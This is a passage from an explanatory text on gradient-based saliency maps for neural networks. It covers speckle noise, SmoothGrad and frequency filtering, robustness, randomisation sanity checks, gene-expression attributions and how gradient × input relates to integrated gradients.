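In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues trace much of the speckle to the layers that shrink an image inside the network. They used the Fourier transform to split each map into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). On average over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods contained more fine patterns than maps from methods that cover parts of the image and rerun the model.

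Max pooling replaces each small block of values with the largest one. In the backward pass, that value receives the block's whole derivative and the others receive zero. For example, if a block holds 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 and the derivative from the next layer is 4, max pooling passes back 4, 0, 0 and 0. Average pooling would pass back 1 to each. Across the image, max pooling therefore produces isolated spikes, while average pooling would produce even patches.

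Striding, where a filter moves more than one pixel at a time, has a similar effect. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, it covers every second pixel twice and the others once. When all the weights and incoming derivatives are 1, the pixels' derivatives alternate between 1 and 2.

In ResNet50, a common image classifier, Muzellec and colleagues found that the share of fine patterns in the gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling changed the result markedly. So at least some of the speckle comes from the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

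### Is the noise an error?

A network with a speckled gradient is sensitive to speckle in the image. Backpropagation computes the derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, so the speckle isn't a calculation error. If we split the gradient into a coarse part and a fine part, then move the image a small distance along the fine part, the output changes by that distance times the fine part's length.

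The model's sensitivity to fine patterns may be irrelevant to the person reading the map. Coarse and fine patterns are perpendicular, so the fine part of the gradient has no effect on the predicted response to a coarse change, such as brightening the whole dog. Muzellec and colleagues removed the fine part and used the rest to predict how the model's output would respond to changes in the image. The predictions were nearly as accurate as with the full gradient, and better than with a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random numbers. They conclude that the fine patterns are uninformative and can count as noise. This is too strong if it covers every possible change, because when the change is itself a fine pattern, the filtered gradient predicts no response, while the full gradient gives the right first-order answer.

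There is also indirect evidence that fine patterns matter to some networks. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) computes attributions from many altered copies of an image, and can alter coarse and fine patterns separately. On two of the five image classifiers tested, the attributions did best in a removal test when the alterations favoured fine patterns.

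The speckle therefore accurately measures sensitivity to tiny changes, but it misleads anyone who reads the scores as contributions. In the zigzag network, the derivative at *x* = 0.51 is 32, so gradient × input gives *x* a score of 16.3. But setting *x* to 0 lowers the output by only 0.32.

### Curvature and instability

For a smooth function, we can estimate how much a small change in the input alters the gradient. The Hessian, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which feature *i*'s derivative changes as feature *j* changes. If the input moves by a small vector δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ. With *g* for the gradient, the score of feature *i* changes by about

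δ_i g_i + x_i (Hδ)_i.

The first term comes from the change in the feature's own value, and the second from the change in its derivative. For the product *ab* at *a* = 1 and *b* = 100, both features have a score of 100. If *a* rises to 1.1, the first term adds 10 to the score of *a*. The derivative with respect to *b* also rises from 1 to 1.1, so the second term adds 10 to the score of *b*, although *b* has not changed.

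Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a model with a single unit, f(x) = h(w·x). Its gradient is h′(w·x)·w, so moving the input by δ changes the gradient by at most

(largest |h″|) · |w|² · |δ|.

Maps should therefore be more stable when the weights are small and the activation function bends gently. The bound doesn't apply directly to a ReLU, whose second derivative is zero on either side of its corner and undefined at the corner. If we replace the ReLU with a smooth curve, the bound grows without limit as the curve approaches the ReLU. In a ReLU network, stability depends on how many corners a step crosses and how much the slope changes at each one.

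Researchers have known for years that a map can change a lot even when the prediction stays the same. Bhusal and colleagues cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), as one of the papers that documented this. People can also deliberately change a map without changing the prediction.

### Averaging and filtering the gradient

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and others proposed in 2017, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

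SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k),

where each ε_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As *n* grows, this average approaches the gradient of a different function, F(x), which is the mean of f(x + ε) over all possible noise. *F* is a blurred version of *f* without sharp corners. If no gradient of *f* is longer than *G*, a step of length δ changes the gradient of *F* by at most about 0.8·Gδ/σ. More noise therefore gives a more stable map, but one that depends on inputs further from the original.

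For the saturating function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the smoothed slope at *x* with σ = 0.5 is the probability that the noisy input is below 1.

| x | output | gradient × input | smoothed slope | x × smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

SmoothGrad removes the sudden drop between 0.9 and 1.1. At *x* = 2, the score is still close to zero because few of the noisy copies reach the sloping part of the function. The smoothed scores also don't add up to the output, even in a bias-free ReLU network, because they use the gradient of *F* rather than *f*. In the zigzag network with σ = 0.1, the slopes of 32 and −32 cancel almost completely near *x* = 0.51. SmoothGrad therefore gives *x* a score near zero, as if it hardly mattered, although the output moves between 0 and 1 each time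 *x* changes by 1/32.

Each noisy copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so 50 copies take about 50 times as much computation as one gradient. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

FORGrad, the filter that Muzellec and colleagues propose, takes much less computation. It removes patterns finer than a chosen cut-off from the gradient before any multiplication by the input. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that scored best in a removal test on 1,280 images, then evaluated the filter on other images. In their example for gradient × input, the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered, so the filter kept only very coarse patterns.

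The table gives the results for ResNet50. The removal score is higher when the class's probability falls quickly as pixels are deleted from highest-scored to lowest, and rises quickly as they are restored in the same order. The third column measures how much adding noise to the image changes the map.

| method | removal score (higher is better) | change under noise (lower is better) | seconds per 100 images |
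|---|---|---|---|
| raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.22 | 46.6 |
| raw gradient, filtered | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| gradient × input, filtered | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad, filtered | 0.37 | 0.21 | 48.3 |

SmoothGrad took about 60 times as long as a single gradient. Its maps were far more stable but did only slightly better in the removal test, so reducing instability doesn't by itself make a map much better at finding the pixels that matter. Filtering improved the removal score more and added almost no computation. However, Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off to improve that score. On another test, which correlates a map's scores with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, gradient × input scored 0.36 with or without the filter. They argue that this test is biased towards maps with fine patterns. The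 filter also made less difference for a vision transformer than for convolutional networks.

Filtering also breaks completeness. The filtered scores sum to the inner product of the original gradient with a filtered copy of the image, which generally doesn't equal the output, even if the network has no biases.

### Alignment and the decision boundary

Another approach is to train the model to have a smoother gradient. Researchers had noticed that networks trained to resist adversarial examples have clearer gradient maps, in which parts of the photographed object are recognisable. Etmann and colleagues tried to explain this with their alignment measure, the absolute length of the input's projection onto the gradient.

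We can prove the earlier claim that alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary in a bias-free linear model with two classes. The sign of w·x decides the class, so to reach the boundary we have to add a vector *e* such that w·(x + e) = 0, which means |w·e| = |w·x|. The absolute value of an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so |w·e| ≤ |w|·|e|, and therefore |e| ≥ |w·x|/|w|. Moving along *w* achieves this minimum. Since *w* is the gradient, |w·x|/|w| is the alignment.

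With several logits, we need the gradient of the difference between the chosen class's logit and that of its closest competing class. In the small bias-free network from earlier, A minus B at (2, 1) is 3 and its gradient is (3, −3), with length 4.24. The alignment is 3/4.24 ≈ 0.71, which equals the distance from (2, 1) to the nearest point where the two logits tie, (1.5, 1.5). The gradient of logit A alone gives 1.58, more than twice that distance. Biases further weaken the connection between alignment and distance, because they shift the boundary without entering the inner product.

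To test how far this holds in trained networks, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 classifiers of handwritten digits and fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs at seven settings. They penalized the squared length of the loss gradient, which makes networks more robust, and varied the strength of the penalty. For each model, they then searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 images that altered the model's label.

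On ImageNet, models with greater median robustness also had greater median alignment. The same was true on digits until alignment levelled off. For individual images, alignment correlated strongly with estimated distance to the decision boundary on digits, but not visibly on ImageNet. A clear map of one photograph is therefore no evidence that the network's answer for that photograph is hard to change.

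In the ImageNet results, the median inner product between an image and the gradient of its predicted class was about zero, so the gradient × input scores for that class summed to a negative number for roughly half the images. For the difference between the top two logits, the inner product accounted for more of the difference as the robust-training penalty increased, so the scores came closer to completeness.

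### Feature leakage and off-manifold robustness

A gradient map can highlight a part of the image that holds no evidence, because that part held evidence in other training images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call this feature leakage. It can arise even in a linear model. Suppose each image has two patches. One holds +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other is empty. The informative patch is on the left in some images and on the right in others. The sum of the two patches classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1) for every image. The raw gradient map therefore gives the empty patch as much weight as the informative one.

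Gradient × input removes this leak if the empty patch has a value of exactly zero. For the image (1, 0), the scores are (1, 0). But if the empty patch always has a grey value of 0.5, and the model subtracts 0.5 to compensate, the scores are (1, 0.5), so the empty patch gets a nonzero score again.

According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of robust models do highlight the informative regions and ignore distracting ones. The paper offers an explanation based on the set of realistic images, called a manifold, which is a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels. At any image, we can split the gradient into a part along the manifold, pointing towards other realistic images, and a part perpendicular to it, pointing towards something like static.

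If we add a small amount of Gaussian noise *u* to the input, the output changes by about g·u, and the mean square of this change is proportional to |g|². If we keep only the part of the noise perpendicular to the manifold, the mean square is proportional to |g_off|², where g_off is the perpendicular part of the gradient. The ratio |g_off|²/|g|² is therefore both the share of the model's response to noise that comes from unrealistic changes and the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its perpendicular part. For example, if the gradient's parts have lengths 4 along the manifold and 3 perpendicular to it, the ratio is 9/25, or 36 per cent. If unrealistic changes account for little of the response, the gradient must lie mostly along the manifold.

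Standard methods of robust training penalise sensitivity in all directions equally, so it isn't obvious why they should reduce the perpendicular part more. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose its sensitivity to static without misclassifying any training image. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, support this. Strengthening the robustness term first made the networks less sensitive to unrealistic changes, while their sensitivity to realistic ones stayed about the same. With a much stronger term, sensitivity to realistic changes fell as well, and accuracy dropped steeply.

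Gradients looked most natural at intermediate robustness, judging by how closely they matched the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical of the data. In another experiment, which added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distraction, even an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust network.

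They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training favours the perpendicular directions. Their account also doesn't imply that the map will be clear when the whole image carries information. If the background helps to predict the label, even an ideal classifier's gradient will highlight the background, and a viewer might mistake that for noise.

### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

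Adversarial training alters each training image within a small limit to raise the loss, then trains the network on the altered image. Bhusal and colleagues combined it with a smoothing block, which blurs the values in an early layer, mixes the channels and adds the result back to the original values. They compared three versions of each network on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (photographs in ten classes). The table shows results for raw gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. In the relative change rows, which measure how much the map changes relative to the logits, lower is better.

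| | ordinary training | adversarial training | adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10: concentration on few pixels | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: relative change | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10: removal test | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
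| ImageNette: relative change | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette: removal test | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and kept them more similar when the researchers added noise to the image. But relative to the change in the logits, the maps changed more than the ordinary network's did. Smoothing reversed part of this increase on ImageNette and almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network still had the lowest relative change on all three datasets. Results on the removal test clearly improved only on ImageNette, where accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points.

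They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps of clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs from 1 to 5, without telling them which network produced each map. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information rose from 2.08 for ordinary training to 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Ratings of trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. But on both datasets, the networks whose classifications the students trusted more misclassified about twice as many images as the ordinary ones.

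### Explaining a different model

If a hospital wants to know why its present model labelled a scan "pneumonia", retraining the model to get a clearer map won't explain that decision, because the retrained network is a different function. On ImageNette, the ordinary network was 96.3 per cent accurate and the smoothed one 66.6 per cent, so they must disagree on at least 29.7 per cent of the images. Even where they agree, they may rely on different evidence.

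Even ordinary fine-tuning can change the area a map highlights without changing the predicted label. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks on chest X-rays and made maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. They measured the overlap between the maps from before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means the highlighted area stayed the same. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

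| network | overlap with LayerCAM | overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone making a claim about stability has to name the attribution method. They didn't test gradient × input, and we can't tell from their figures whether the maps changed because the network relies on different features or because of the attribution method. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a map from one version of a model applies to the next.

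The objection no longer applies if the hospital deploys the retrained model, because the clearer map then describes the model in use. The hospital must still decide whether the clarity and robustness are worth the lost accuracy. SmoothGrad has a milder form of the same problem, since its map describes the blurred function *F* while the original model makes the predictions. This is easy to check for a single scan by averaging the model's outputs over the same noisy copies. If the average differs much from the original output, the smoothed map describes a different output from the one the model gave.

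## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

Gradient × input copies some of the input onto the map. A black pixel with a value of zero scores zero in every model, while a bright pixel usually gets a large positive or negative score. The map for a handwritten 3 therefore tends to look like a 3. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing about digits, can give a map with the same outline, so the outline doesn't show that a trained network recognised the digit by its strokes.

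In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed procedure that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, so it can't explain a classifier's decision, but its output for three photographs looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps of the same photographs. They then ran two experiments to test which attribution methods depend on what a network has learned. In one they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and in the other they trained it on wrong labels.

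### Randomising the weights

If randomising a network's weights doesn't change the map a method gives, the map can't depend on what the network learned, and it can't help anyone find a fault in the network. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the output and randomised one more layer at each step until every layer was random. In the other, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. The two versions gave similar results.

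The largest network tested was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which was randomised in 17 steps. Two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, were each trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. On digits, their test accuracies were 99.2 and 98.7 per cent.

They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the features come in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated;
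- the same rank correlation after taking absolute values;
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch;
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each part of the two pictures.

As a check, they compared maps from the raw gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients with maps of random numbers. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

Randomising the weights changed the raw gradient map and the map from Grad-CAM, which weights the activity in a late layer. The map from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. So did the map from Guided Grad-CAM, which is the product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the Guided Backprop map is almost impossible to tell from the map for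 the same network with completely random weights.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the answer depends on the similarity measure. In an Inception v3 example, a bird is still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of the network have been randomised. The maps also remain similar to the originals by rank correlation of absolute values, structural similarity and the edge measure. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. On this measure, gradient × input, integrated gradients and the raw gradient gave the same results for Inception v3.

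The choice of measure also matters for Grad-CAM. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" counts it among the methods that pass, but when the weights of Inception v3 were randomized, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as Guided Backprop's, as measured by structural similarity.

### Training on shuffled labels

The second experiment used networks trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Training continued until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. A large network can do this by memorising the images, but it can only guess on new ones. The experiment then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't be showing anything about the relationship between images and labels. For example, if a network trained on randomly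 assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map wouldn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

| method | random weights | shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| raw gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backprop | map stays the same | map changes, but most of the digit still scores positive |
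| gradient × input | outline stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |
| integrated gradients | outline stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |

Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the gradient × input map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. The effect was clearest for images of digits, whose background is exactly zero, but it also appeared for images of clothing.

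### Why the outline survives

To separate the input's influence from the network's, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network and multiplied an image, pixel by pixel, by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they compared the two products, the image's structure dominated, especially for images with many zero-valued pixels.

A simplified digit shows how strong this can be. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are ink with a value of 1 and the rest are exactly 0. We make two maps by multiplying the image by two independent sets of random derivatives, which are as likely to be positive as negative. In both maps the background is blank and the ink is a speckle of positive and negative scores, so the digit is easy to recognise. The rank correlation of the signed scores is about zero, but the rank correlation of the absolute scores is about 0.98. The second correlation is high because the background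 pixels tie for last place in both maps, which counts as agreement, even though the order of the ink pixels in one map is unrelated to their order in the other.

A map can therefore keep its outline while the ranking of the features inside it becomes random. Excluding the zero-valued pixels would have lowered the 0.98 to about zero.

The effect is weaker for photographs because fewer of their pixels are exactly zero. If pixel values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the derivatives follow a bell curve, the ordinary correlation between the absolute scores is about 0.3, compared with 0.58 for the simplified digit. People can still see the shape, because whole regions with values near zero stay dim and regions with extreme values stay strong.

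The outline is a correct part of the scores. In a linear model with random weights, a pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing compared with a baseline of zero, and each other pixel contributes its value times a random weight, so the correct contributions are a noisy copy of the image. Someone who wants contributions should therefore expect to see the input's outline in every map, whether or not the network has been trained, and the outline is not evidence about the network. That evidence is in the signs of the scores and in which nonzero features score highest.

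The raw gradient also reflects the image's structure. For example, a network might take a row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, apply a ReLU to each difference and add up the results. The differences are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle unit is on, and the gradient is (0, −1, 1, 0). It is nonzero only at the edge, even though the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same behaviour for a layer of 3 × 3 filters. Each pixel's derivative there depends only on which nearby units are on, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area. They suggest, more tentatively, that something similar might happen in deeper networks.

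Sundararajan and Taly showed in a 2018 reply, cited in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if one keeps the signs of the scores. This agrees with the signed results in the original experiments. The finding doesn't help people who view heatmaps of absolute values or of positive scores only, since both displays remove much of the information that distinguishes a trained network from a random one.

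### How the task affects the test

A method fails the randomisation test if its map stays the same when the model is randomised. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may cause this result, rather than a fault in the method. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may highlight it too if the network passes on some information about the picture. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model.

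They put this in terms of causes. The task determines which images we test on and also what the trained network learns, so it can confound the comparison between trained and random networks. Their remedy is to consider several tasks that could have included the same image *x*, and to average the differences:

Σ_t P(t | x) · [map of *x* for a model trained on task *t* − map of *x* for a random model],

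where P(t | x) is the probability that *x* came from task *t*. The original test corresponds to using only the usual task.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on features that a random network would not single out. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half digits. Its Guided Backprop maps differed clearly from those of a random network, even on whole digits. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

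The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, placed in random positions. Each pair had one photograph from each of two groups of classes, and the correct label was always the class from the first group, here "espresso". After training, a ResNet18 network reached about 77 per cent accuracy, and its maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a random network, and of the same network before this training, highlighted both photographs. This was true of both Guided Backprop and the raw gradient.

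One task on which the maps change is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model, but it doesn't make the method more useful on ordinary digits, where its maps look the same for trained and random networks. The evidence also consists of example maps, not measurements over many images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the revised test may be too easy to help anyone choose between the two methods, since both pass it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites their work and likewise warns that a sanity check can't establish whether a method is valid independently of the model and the task.

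### What randomising the top layers preserves

Binder and colleagues tried to explain why two kinds of test gave contradictory results. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they covered the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and recorded how far the model's output fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the raw gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test roughly reversed this order. Several of the researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the question, but readers can check their two explanations independently.

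Their first explanation is that the test rewards noise. Apart from small constants, and for patches that average zero, the structural similarity of two maps A and B is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_AB is their covariance and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation both have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6, so their similarity is 0.6. If we add independent noise of variance 1 to both maps, the covariance stays at 0.6 but the variances double, and the similarity falls to 0.3. The method now appears twice as sensitive to the model, though its maps carry no more information. A map of pure random numbers would score best of all. Since the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, as the previous section described, the raw gradient gets an unearned advantage, and gradient × input inherits some of it.

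The second explanation is that randomising the weights from the top layer down preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights, so a correct map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of the image classifier VGG-16 and gave the rest five different sets of random weights. In maps made by relevance propagation, faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent, and the lake and the grass stayed mostly blank.

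Strong activations also tend to stay influential after weights are randomised. Suppose one hidden unit has a value of 10 and another a value of 1, and both get fresh random weights from the same bell curve centred on zero. If the first unit's contribution is positive, the chance that the second unit contributes at least as much is only about 3 per cent. In networks with skip connections, the signal can also bypass the randomised layer. In one experiment that randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, the logits for three test images still correlated with the original ones, so the map could be expected to stay similar.

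These arguments explain some of the resemblance between gradient × input maps before and after partial randomisation, but not the resemblance in the experiment with random numbers. That experiment had no lower layers to preserve anything, so the outline came from the input alone.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanation. They advise using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest ignoring features to which the lower layers don't respond, and subtracting the part of the map that comes through skip connections, but both refinements are hard to define for networks in general. Randomising from the input end instead would remove the strong activations that cause the problem.

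### Untrained networks and gene expression

In gene-expression data, the input's structure is harder to see than the outline of a digit. Each tissue sample gives one number per gene, which measures the gene's activity, and a few genes are far more active than the rest. Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, trained a classifier to distinguish 33 types of tumour using the activity of 60,660 genes, and it reached 93.1 per cent accuracy on test samples.

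Gradient × input gave high scores to genes that biologists already associate with particular organs, such as *KLK3* for the prostate and *ALB* (albumin) for the liver. Grundy also compared the high-scoring genes with published lists of genes whose activity changes when researchers disturb cells. Gradient × input gave 54 statistically significant associations with these lists, compared with none for the raw gradient and an average of 14.9 for random sets of genes with matching activity.

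The biological associations don't establish that gradient × input scores reflect what the classifier learned. Attributions from untrained networks also gave significant associations, more than the matched random genes did, and these associations fitted the right tissues. The same was true of a ranking of genes by their average activity, which involves no network.

A second test separated the rankings better. Grundy replaced the values of the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how much the classification margin fell. This margin is usually the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

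| ranking of genes | fall in margin (logits) | what the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | 29.3 | whether another attribution method finds equally influential genes |
| gradient × input | 28.6 | |
| attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 | the input and the architecture, without training |
| average activity | 17.1 | the input alone |
| raw gradient | under 1 | the derivatives, without the input |
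| random genes with matching activity | under 1 | a gene's level of activity, without its identity |

Gradient × input does far better than a random choice of genes, but it beats the untrained network's ranking by only 8.7 logits, and that ranking already achieves about 70 per cent of the fall. A likely reason is that an untrained network's derivatives are unrelated to the tumour types, so the largest products mostly belong to the most active genes. Replacing a very large value changes the classifier's input a lot, and some of the most active genes, such as albumin in the liver, also identify the tissue.

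Gradient × input beats both the untrained network and average activity, so the trained derivatives must add something. The raw gradient's poor result is consistent with this, because the raw gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

In another model, the derivatives outweighed a gene's activity. *LeCellModel* (2026) ranks 3,000 genes in immune cells from patients with a lung disease. The gene *SPP1* is active in 92 per cent of the cells in one group, and a standard comparison of activity between groups ranks it 8th. The raw gradient ranks it 2,875th. Multiplying by the input raises it to 414th, but its small derivative still keeps it far from the top. In contrast, *SIGLEC15*, active in half of the same group of cells, ranks 9th by gradient × input and 43rd by the comparison of activity. How much the input dominates therefore has to be measured for each model and dataset.

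Grundy also compared the genes that the method picked out for different networks. The overlap was low, with an average Jaccard index (the number of shared genes divided by the number of genes in either set) of 0.23 between networks that started from different random weights and 0.20 between different configurations. Two sets of equal size with an index of 0.23 share about 37 per cent of their genes. Many genes mark the same tissue, so each network may rely on a different selection, but we can't tell from the overlap whether this is the explanation or the scores are unreliable. Grundy adds that the associations mostly reflect the tissue a tumour came from, not what makes it malignant.

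### Which controls to ask for

The easiest control is to shuffle the derivatives among the features and then multiply by the input as usual. This keeps the input and the spread of the derivatives but no longer pairs each derivative with its own feature. If the shuffled map looks as convincing as the real one, the real map's appearance comes from the input. For genes or laboratory measurements, ranking them by average value serves the same purpose.

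Comparing the map with one from an untrained model also accounts for the effect of the architecture. The untrained model should have the same layers and receive the same preprocessed inputs, and it should be tested with several sets of random weights, since one set may be unusual. The comparison should keep the signs and leave out features whose value is zero, because the blank background would otherwise inflate the agreement. A map that explains what the model learned must differ clearly from the untrained map, but a map of random numbers would too. Grundy's second test, which replaces the top genes in the trained classifier, is therefore a useful addition.

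Finally, training a second network on the same data from different starting weights shows whether a finding depends on one training run. Agreement between the networks matters less to a doctor who asks why a particular network flagged a scan than to a biologist who wants to use the highest-scoring genes as markers of a disease. The biologist is making a claim about the disease, and should look first at the genes that score highly in several networks.

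## How is the score related to other attribution scores?

For the tumour classifier in the previous section, gradient × input and integrated gradients selected genes with almost the same influence on the output. This is less surprising given that gradient × input is a rough numerical estimate of integrated gradients that uses the gradient at one point instead of many. Other widely used scores, such as occlusion, Shapley values, LIME and Grad-CAM, measure different things, so they can differ for the same prediction even when all are calculated correctly.

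### Integrated gradients in one step

Integrated gradients compares an input *x* with a baseline *b*. The score of feature *i* is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(b + α(x − b)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative with respect to feature *i* along that line. The score measures how much of the total change in the output came from that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image models and an all-zero embedding for text models.

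The scores are complete because, over each tiny stretch of the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's movement times its derivative. Adding up these changes gives f(x) − f(b). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies the formula with the Aumann–Shapley method, an older rule for sharing costs.

Software estimates the integral by averaging the derivative at *m* evenly spaced points:

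(x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for *k* = 1, …, *m*.

With a baseline of zeros and *m* = 1, the sum evaluates the gradient only at the input, and the formula becomes x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x), which is gradient × input. This holds because the sum uses the gradient at the end of each step. If it used the gradient at the start, a single step would multiply the input by the gradient at the baseline.

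*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the estimated scores and f(x) − f(b) equals the numerical error in the integral. The same holds for gradient × input, which is the one-step estimate (*m* = 1). When we added a bias to our small network, the scores for A summed to 5 but the output changed by 4, so the estimate was off by 1.

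More steps reduce the error but take more computation. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5 per cent. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared smaller numbers of steps with 300 for AlexNet and found that 128 were enough. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so 128 steps take about 128 times as much computation as gradient × input.

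In a ReLU network without biases, those extra steps don't change the scores. Scaling the input leaves the same units on, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to *x*. In our network without biases, the row for A is (3, −1) at every point between (0, 0) and (2, 1), so both methods give (6, −1).

More generally, if f(kx) = kᵖ·f(x) with *p* at least 1, integrated gradients equals gradient × input divided by *p*. This is because the gradient at αx is αᵖ⁻¹ times the gradient at *x*, and the average of αᵖ⁻¹ as α goes from 0 to 1 is 1/p. For a product of two features, *p* is 2, so integrated gradients gives half the score.

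### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

f(x) − f(x with x_i set to b_i).

Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature while everything else stays in place. Zeiler and Fergus did this one patch at a time by sliding a grey square over an image. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, gradient × input is a first-order estimate of the occlusion score.

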